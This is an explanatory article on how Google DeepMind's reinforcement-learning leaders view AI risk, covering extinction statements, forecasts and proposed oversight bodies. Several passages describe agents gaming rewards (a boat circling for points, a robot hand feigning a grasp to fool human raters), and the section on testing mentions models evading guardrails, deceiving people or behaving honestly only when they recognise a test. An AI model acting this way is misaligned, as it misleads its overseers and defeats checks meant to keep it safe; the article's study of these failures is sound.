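# What Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning leaders say about AI risk

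## The people, and the ideas needed to follow them

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It builds the Gemini models and first became famous for programs that learned to play games better than the best human players. Much of that work used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Several people who built the laboratory on this method have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe and that people can build it safely. The best known are Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and David Silver.

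### Hassabis, Legg, Silver and Sutton

Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, as Gizmodo noted in *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google bought the company in 2014. Before DeepMind, Hassabis programmed games and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from known examples rather than by trial and error. The examples were about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, as he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, recount in their conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026).

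Hassabis was chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). In a note to staff that accompanied the change, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand", as quoted in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (9to5Google, 2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In his earlier conversation with Manyika, he had said that current systems were not close to it.

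Legg is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter published a formal measure of intelligence, which is roughly how much reward an agent can collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By that measure, being intelligent means being good at reinforcement learning in general. Legg has also written about how reinforcement learning fails, in a 2020 article discussed below. Since September 2026 he has been managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and Manyika, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

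Silver knew Hassabis from university, joined DeepMind near its start and led its reinforcement learning research for many years. Other researchers listen to him mainly because he led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Google DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that he had left, having never formally returned from a sabbatical. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to test its agents in simulation. Silver was therefore a Google DeepMind researcher when he made his 2025 statements, and has spoken as the head of his own firm since leaving.

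Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the proposal for rewards that users can adjust, is outside DeepMind but has ties to people there. He wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, shared the 2024 Turing Award with him, and supervised Silver's doctorate. He also co-founded DeepMind's Alberta laboratory in 2017 and stayed in Alberta when the company closed its Edmonton office in 2023, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow*. He then worked at Keen Technologies, the start-up of the game programmer John Carmack, until July 2026, when he left to start Oak Lab. He doesn't speak for Google or for the mainstream of the field, and Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

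### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by interacting with an environment, such as a Go board, a simulated robot or the cooling system of a data centre. The agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, then receives a new observation and a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into that number.

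Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function scores actions without having to specify the right one, so an agent can find solutions that nobody showed it. They also caution against reading much into the word "agent". It means that the designer does not directly choose the program's actions, and does not imply that the program is aware or responsible.

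A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state it gives the probability of each possible action, and training consists of changing those probabilities. The agent's objective is the total reward over time, so a good policy will often give up reward now for more later. The usual formula for the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Chance plays a part both in the environment and in the policy, so the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. For that reason the agent maximises the expected total, meaning the average over all the ways things could go.

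The value function, V(s), is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state s and keeps to its policy. It measures how good the agent's situation is, whereas reward measures what has just happened. In Go, for example, a designer can set the reward to 0 after every move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. With γ set to 1, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a value of 0.6 means an 80 percent chance of winning. With an accurate value function, a program can detect a blunder at move 40 without playing to the end of the game.

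Early RL programs stored the policy as a table with an entry for each state. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, so no table could hold them. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a state as input, outputs probabilities or values, and applies what it has learned to states it was not trained on.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

One of AlphaGo's networks learned from human games to predict the moves of strong players, then improved through self-play. A search procedure used the program's networks to look ahead only along promising lines. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be a key to the win.

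AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules and random play. At each turn it searched through possible continuations, guided by the network's estimates, and found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the game's actual result. As the network improved, so did the search, which then supplied better training data. AlphaZero learned by itself to defeat the strongest chess, shogi and Go programs, according to the Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS*. A successor, MuZero, mastered many games without being given the rules.

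People who watched this from close up understandably expect AI to exceed human ability elsewhere. The programs had surpassed human players and had become stronger without human examples, and one algorithm had worked for three quite different games. Silver drew the general conclusion on a Google DeepMind podcast in April 2025. He considered large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and said "we want to go beyond what humans know". Kahn uses move 37 to explain the worry about this constraint. Developers commonly refine language models with ratings from human evaluators, who would probably have given move 37 a thumbs-down.

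Hassabis draws a weaker conclusion from the same history. He told Manyika that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as Gemini) will form the backbone of any future AGI, perhaps with a few further breakthroughs on the scale of deep reinforcement learning. The difference matters for safety because a system built on human writing may go wrong in different ways from one that learns nearly everything from its own experience.

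Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Whittlestone and colleagues list the conditions under which the methods of 2021 worked best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward function that an agent cannot easily game, easy and plentiful interaction, and a lot of computing power. Hassabis looks for similar conditions in a problem: a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise. Go meets all these conditions. So does much of mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof, and Silver worked on AlphaProof, a system that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaZero on its own is little evidence about tasks where nobody can write down an exact score, such as advising a patient or running a ministry, which are also the tasks where a wrong score would do the most harm.

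### Alignment, and two ways to miss it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which Legg co-wrote, splits the job into parts. One part is to build algorithms that achieve high reward, but progress on these alone does not produce an aligned agent. Another is to design rewards that capture the intended outcome. A third, for agents that act in the real world, is to keep the agent from tampering with the reward itself, for instance by taking over the computer that calculates it.

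Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI, a rival laboratory. Its researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more than human players on average. The learning worked as it should, since circling earned more points than racing.

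Using human judges does not remove the problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object, but learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss. They place move 37 on the same spectrum as the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another but earned its reward by flipping the brick over. Both are unexpected solutions, and "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". This hardly matters in Go, where winning is the only goal, but in other settings a person who cannot recognise a brilliant solution may also fail to recognise a disastrous one.

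*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) describes the problem mathematically. It calls a pair of reward functions, one true and one a stand-in, hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of the stand-in while lowering that of the true one. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant, and so useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of policies. Even when a pair is hackable, a given training run may not find the harmful change of policy.

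Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. An agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped and dodged as skilfully as before, but in pursuit of the wrong goal. Better rewards are the natural remedy for a boat that drives in circles, but the CoinRun agent would need more varied training, or researchers would need some way to inspect what it had learned.

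### Comparing positions

Public statements about AI risk are hard to compare, because the people who make them are often answering different questions. Four questions separate the positions:

- How serious is the danger?
- Is it technically solvable?
- Should development slow down?
- Who should decide?

A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Two people may agree that AI could kill everyone and that good engineering would prevent it. One may think the engineering needs more time than competition allows, while the other opposes slowing down because less careful rivals would take the lead. Expertise also matters more for some of these questions than for others. Silver's career in reinforcement learning is a good reason to listen to him on whether a reward can be made safe. But technical expertise gives neither him nor Hassabis special standing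 on who should decide, and each has a company with a stake in the answer.

The evidence for what someone believes also varies. A signature on a joint statement shows that a person publicly accepts its wording, but it doesn't explain why, and two people can sign the same sentence with very different estimates of the risk. Readers can test an argument no matter who makes it, and it may be sound even if that person has something to gain. Conduct, meaning what people do with their money, staff and models, takes more commitment than words and is harder to fake.

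It is also harder to interpret. A researcher may leave a large laboratory out of ambition, disagreement, or both. Several people also shape a company's conduct. Kavukcuoglu has run the development of Gemini since August 2026, so a model that Google released that autumn is poor evidence of what Hassabis thinks about caution. Conversely, the essays that Hassabis and Legg publish through the DeepMind Institute present their own arguments and, as Constantin notes, "should not be read as Google's official view".

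## The 2023 extinction statement and how likely its signers think disaster is

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." About 350 scientists, executives and public figures had signed it when it was published.

Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Legg as its Chief AGI Scientist and co-founder, Lila Ibrahim as its chief operating officer, and Ian Goodfellow as a principal scientist. Silver is listed as professor of computer science at Google DeepMind and University College London. James Manyika signed as a senior vice-president of Google's parent company, so all three directors of today's DeepMind Institute are on the list. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, as did Andrew Barto, Sutton's textbook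 co-author. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

### Why it is one sentence, and what a signature means

The organisers thought people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who was privately worried in early 2023 might have kept quiet for fear of looking eccentric. A public list that began with famous scientists and the heads of the leading laboratories removed much of that fear.

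The signers of the 2023 statement had to agree on very little. The organisers kept it to 22 words because a longer text would have given signers more to disagree about, according to TechYes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*, a copy of a report in The Verge.

Hassabis later told a biographer that he had thought hard before signing the statement and would have liked it to include a sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He had in mind Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was publicly dismissing such fears. Hassabis thinks the statement worked in that respect, since it became harder to say that no serious researcher wanted a debate about the risk.

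A signer accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can make this less likely, and that the work deserves a high priority. The statement leaves nearly everything else open, including how likely the disaster is. One signer may fear a system that escapes human control, and another a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. The statement includes no date and no policy. A signer can favour research grants, licences, a treaty or a halt, or even believe that the best way to reduce the risk is to build AGI before less careful people do.

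The comparison with nuclear war also concerns priority, not probability. The headline of the Center's press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", can easily be misread as a claim about probability, but the executives signed only the statement. Signing had some downside, because a chief executive who warns of extinction invites attention from regulators. But it obliged nobody to do anything, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes has called Silver's signature cheap talk.

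### Two statements that asked for more

Before Hassabis signed the extinction statement, he had declined to sign a stronger text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. In the longer term, they wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people are justifiably confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

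Hassabis gave his biographer several reasons for refusing. He doubted that anyone but the signers would stop, asked who would monitor them, and said the whole world would have to pause, including China. He also thought a pause could make matters worse. If AI development stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, he argued, a programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a present-day data centre when it resumed. Safety would then depend on strangers instead of a few company heads who all know one another.

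Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the letter. Its signers had not proposed that volunteers stop alone, and they had asked for a six-month pause, during which chips would improve only a little. The objection about monitoring is much stronger, because the letter contained no method for checking what a laboratory in another country was doing. More than three years later there still wasn't an adequate one. In July 2026 Legg was among 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research, saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers of even this more specific text disagreed with one another in their published comments.

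Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces an early list of the pause letter's signatories. The DeepMind employees on it are the research scientists Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, who all co-wrote the 2020 article on specification gaming with Legg. Legg, Silver, Ibrahim and Goodfellow are not on it, but people kept signing after that copy appeared, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The letter made headlines but had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

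The same institute went further on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), with a statement whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Governments would lift the prohibition only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably.

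Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both this statement and the 2023 one on extinction, told the institute that the newer statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause extinction. He is right about the form, but in practice the scientific condition could keep the prohibition in force for a long time. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said the leading scientists could not agree even on a short list of the checks AI needs, because the science isn't settled.

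The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts five current Google DeepMind employees among the signatories but nobody from the laboratory's corporate leadership, so Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim had not signed by November 2025. Silver and Goodfellow were scientists rather than executives, so the count alone does not show whether they signed, but Hardin does not name either among the prominent signatories. The chief executive of another AI company, Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign.

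The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the 2025 prohibition statement as building on the Center's own 2023 sentence. The later statement continues the same campaign, but signing in 2023 did not commit anyone to a prohibition, so Hassabis did not contradict himself by signing only the weaker text. The two statements differ on the burden of proof. Under the 2025 proposal, developers may not build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who accepts only the 2023 sentence can let developers keep building while researchers study whether it is safe.

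### How likely, and how soon

In a late 2025 interview with Mike Allen of Axios, Hassabis called the probability of catastrophe "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's summary, *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*. He added that a non-zero risk calls for significant resources and attention.

Taken literally, a "non-zero" risk could be as small as a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people. That amounts to eight expected deaths, which nobody would rank with nuclear war. So Hassabis must mean a good deal more than that, and he told his biographer that he suspected the risk was significant. He has been more definite about smaller disasters. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, relays a report that he warned a summit in Dublin in October 2026 of a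 serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

Legg has been more willing to give figures. In 2011 he answered questions for LessWrong, a forum whose members were discussing the dangers of AI well before most researchers were. One question, quoted in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, was how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

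Legg was nearly as uncertain as Hassabis, but his range of 5 to 50 percent is more informative because it is incompatible with both dismissing the danger and thinking disaster almost certain. He gave it fifteen years ago, when DeepMind was a year-old start-up and deep learning did not yet dominate the field, so it is not a reliable guide to his current estimate.

Legg's forecast of when AGI will arrive has hardly moved. In the same interview he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. On his blog that December he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a peak at 2025, a mean of 2028 and a long tail of late dates. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).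 He uses the term for, roughly, a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. He rejected OpenAI president Greg Brockman's view that the age of AGI had begun with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Legg thought the model did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

The unchanged number hides a change of mind. Suppose that Legg's dates in the interview refer to the ends of those years, and spread the 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028 evenly. By September 2026, about 41 percent of the total probability would lie in the past, in years when AGI did not in fact arrive. Of the remaining 59 points only about 9 fall before the end of 2028, so someone who had learned nothing else since 2011 should by now have cut the forecast to about 15 percent. The narrower curve on his blog gives roughly 25 percent. Legg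 still says 50, so the progress he has seen must have made him expect AGI sooner than his original reasoning would. (Or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011. Both may be true.)

In less than a year, Hassabis openly brought the middle of his forecast range for AGI forward by about four years. In the Axios interview he expected AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. At Stanford he put it at about 2030, "plus or minus a year". In July 2026, while still chief executive, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". By October, in his new role as chair, he expected it in two to three years, or about 2028 to 2029, and Kanchwala quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". He also sets a demanding standard for AGI, proposing to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see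 whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

He will predict when AGI will arrive to within a year or so, but he won't estimate the risk even roughly. This is partly justified, because forecasters of AI progress can extrapolate from years of measurements and check their predictions as they go, whereas nobody has a record of civilisations building AGI from which to count the failures. But his forecasts also show how much his estimates can shift, and they bear on the risk, since he thinks safety depends on having enough time.

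### From uncertainty to cautious optimism

The July essay contains Hassabis's clearest argument for how to act under this ignorance. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Nobody knows for sure what will happen, and even the experts disagree.
2. The stakes are very high. AGI could bring a new golden age of science and abundance, or humans could lose control of systems that improve themselves.
3. With so much unknown and so much to gain or lose, the right strategy is "proceeding with cautious optimism".
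4. So people should go on building AGI, with policies that reward responsibility and security.

The claims about uncertainty and stakes are hard to dispute. The problem is the rule in step 3, which combines advice to be careful with advice to proceed. The case for being careful is much better.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed all three statements, makes that case in a set of answers to common questions. Bengio argues that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm could be so large. A little algebra makes the point more exact. Say that building AGI now carries a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost L. Further safety work would lower the probability to q, but the delay would cost D, because the benefits of AGI would arrive later. Waiting is the better choice when

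(p − q) × L > D

Nobody has to know p exactly to use this. If L is the lives of the eight billion people now alive, a delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. So even if AGI ended all death immediately, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would save more lives in expectation than it lost. A two-year delay would lose more than it saved, unless L also includes future generations, which would make L vastly larger. The size of D therefore matters, and wanting cures sooner is a serious reason not to delay.

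Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for care. Someone who has no reason to trust an estimate of 0.1 percent over one of 20 percent should act on something like the average, about 10 percent, which is a hundred times the lower estimate but only half the higher one. If research can reduce the uncertainty, that is another reason to wait, because a society that waits can still build AGI later, while extinction is irreversible.

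But uncertainty and high stakes are not enough to justify proceeding. The pause letter's signers started from the same two facts and concluded that developers should stop until they had good grounds for confidence. Hassabis needs a further premise to conclude that developers should proceed, and his statements contain several.

One is his faith in human ingenuity. At Stanford he said humanity has always worked things out "when the chips are down". That record is weak evidence about extinction, because if humanity had already gone extinct, nobody would be here to examine it. Most past successes also came after mistakes that people survived and learned from.

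Hassabis has weakened the case for another candidate, the benefits of AGI. He told the same audience that, if he had a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took perhaps ten years longer. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold could have delivered cures in the meantime. If so, much of what people hope to gain from AGI does not depend on getting it quickly, and D is smaller than it seems.

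Competition is a better argument for continuing. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis calls the situation a prisoners' dilemma, because a company that takes extra time over safety loses ground to one that doesn't, even though every company would be better off if all of them took care. This may justify one laboratory in continuing when the others won't stop. It doesn't show that the race as a whole is worthwhile, and if anything it favours an agreement that binds everyone.

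He could also argue that researchers learn to control advanced systems by building them, and he told his biographer that control may turn out to be much easier than people expect. Learning by building is a fair reason to build the next model as long as its failures are small enough to survive, but it becomes a weaker reason as systems become more capable.

Hassabis's optimism is conditional. In the July essay he is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he says that the field and wider society are not doing so. His forecasts since then have left less time to meet that condition.

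LeCun is sure that there is a safe way to build AI. Hassabis agrees that there may be one, but objects that nobody yet knows what it is, and that even if LeCun built AI correctly, nothing would stop half the world from building it the wrong way. Both objections apply equally to Google DeepMind. The July essay addresses the second by proposing a US-led standards body that would test the most capable models. Hassabis's only answer to the first is his confidence that researchers will find a safe method if they have enough time.

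## Hassabis's proposals for oversight bodies, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Hassabis proposed international institutions that would study AI and might eventually inspect it. In July 2026, he proposed an American standards body that would test new models before their release. Between the two proposals, international talks on AI safety went badly, and the US government froze one company's best models overnight without having a procedure for doing so.

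### Three borrowed institutions

Hassabis made his 2023 proposal in an interview with The Guardian, shortly before Britain held a global summit on AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change and to respond to it faster. The first step would be a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to establish the facts, which his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had also recently proposed. Hassabis also hoped for an equivalent of CERN for joint research, and then an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to carry out inspections.

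Two United Nations bodies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research rather than do its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists report what the literature supports and how confident people can be in those findings, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This process is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for governments to dispute later. An AI counterpart would report on what current systems can do, how well safeguards work and where researchers disagree. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, is already close to this.

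The slowness matters much more for AI, because a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, longer than Hassabis now expects to wait for AGI. Climate scientists also study an atmosphere that anyone can measure, whereas a few companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI. The IPCC is a discouraging model for anyone who wants action, because a scientific panel can tell governments what experts know but can't make them act on it. Global emissions are higher than they were in 1988. In an April 2025 interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Hassabis said he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to do much good.

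CERN does its own research. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its members share the costs, and its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results.

Hassabis has used the CERN comparison for two different things. In 2023 he spoke of a CERN for AI safety, which could be a laboratory that works out how to control systems built elsewhere. At Stanford he meant a laboratory that would build AGI itself. According to a listener's notes on an interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still considers a "CERN for AI" the best path for the final few years. A safety laboratory can exist alongside a commercial race, but a joint project to build AGI would become another competitor unless the companies gave up the race and joined it.

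The analogy between CERN and a joint AI laboratory fails on commercial competition and secrecy. When physicists at CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, no company was trying to find it first and sell it. CERN runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Alphabet alone spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly servers and data centres. CERN can publish its findings without doing harm because nobody can make a weapon out of the Higgs boson, but a joint AI laboratory would sometimes discover things that it ought to keep secret.

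The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then count and weigh it, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal secret enrichment. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a country's records don't match what inspectors find, the agency's board can take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't shut anything down itself.

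An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and advanced chips are the best candidate. Few factories can make them, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, in buildings that use enough electricity to be noticed. But the same chips are also used for homework help and weather forecasting, so finding them proves very little unless inspectors also know what the chips are computing.

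The computing power needed to build a dangerous model would also keep falling, whereas the IAEA's figure for plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a limit just low enough to cover a dangerous model today would have to be 32 times lower in five years to cover an equally dangerous one.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are closer to the finished bomb, but they are only a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. An inspector's inventory would still show nothing missing.

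The most serious difference may be political. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. If an AI inspectorate gave the leading powers the same exemption, it could not require inspections in the United States or China, where companies build nearly all the most capable models.

### From an international plan to an American one

Governments set up mostly national bodies after the British summit. That summit and a later one in Seoul led to AI safety institutes in several countries, including Britain and the United States, according to Chatham House, a London think-tank.

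By February 2025 Hassabis sounded discouraged. He was in Paris for another summit, where the US and Britain refused to sign the closing statement on AI safety. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said any rules had "to be international" because otherwise nations would compete, but the world seemed to find cooperation very difficult. He cited climate policy as evidence. He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society all to take part, but had no more specific proposal for doing better.

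Two months later he told Perrigo that international standards and cooperation were what kept him up at night. In the same interview he defended Google's decision to loosen its ban on military work. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He didn't draw any conclusion about oversight from this, but it would give him a reason to prefer rules that start in the United States over rules that wait for China to agree.

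The US government meanwhile became more interested in testing. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. He also told federal agencies to develop benchmarks for AI's cyber abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information on vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

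The same month, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict which technologies may go to foreigners, and officials had not written them for this purpose. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, with no established protocol to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first gave GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

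Hassabis called the Anthropic affair "a bit of a wake-up call" in an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published alongside his essay on 14 July. The essay doesn't mention the affair, which can't have been the origin of the plan, since he had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other heads of laboratories and European officials. But it gave him a good argument. The government had shown that it was willing to stop a model, so the laboratories would face oversight either way, and the remaining question was whether they would know the rules.

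Hassabis also cited the risks themselves, describing the AI-driven cyber threats of 2026 as "warning shots". He told Axios that within 18 months, those cyber abilities and much more serious biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models that no government could control. (Anyone can download and run an open-source, or open-weight, model.) He added that the major laboratories' future models would be dangerous too.

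### How the standards body would work

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, mainly through fees. It writes rules for them, examines their books, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and supervises its work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA.

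The AI version would also have federal oversight and get most of its money from industry. Hassabis says the funding has to be substantial, to attract first-rate staff and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale testing. Government salaries are unlikely to match what AI companies pay people who can find hidden flaws in frontier models. The board would include technical experts and representatives of open-source development. He told Axios that most of its members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

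To see how the process would work, imagine that a company called Larch has trained a model called Heron.

Larch first has to find out whether Heron is "Frontier-class". This depends on its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The body chooses the benchmarks and thresholds and updates them as AI improves. Heron scores above the thresholds, so Larch becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages it to publish a technical description of the model, protect its computers, vet its key staff and spend enough on safety research. If Heron had scored below the thresholds, as most models from start-ups and universities would, Larch could have released it without any review.

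Next, Larch hands Heron over for testing up to 30 days before its planned release. As written, 30 days is the most notice that a company would give, and the essay contains no minimum.

The testers would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. They would measure how much Heron could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. They would also let it work as an agent and watch for attempts to get round its safety guardrails or deceive people, and check that its images carry a digital watermark and that it reasons in words people can read. These tests correspond to the two dangers Hassabis described to Perrigo: bad actors who misuse AI, and AI that escapes control as it becomes more autonomous. The tests for misuse are easier to interpret because a model either produces a working attack or it doesn't, whereas a model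 may behave honestly in a test only because it has recognised the test.

At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the Frontier Labs, so Larch would know roughly what they covered. Developers can then overfit, tuning a model to do well on the expected questions without making it safer in general. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop held-out tests that the companies never see, and to replace tests that are no longer useful, perhaps every quarter to start with. He would also like outside auditors to help.

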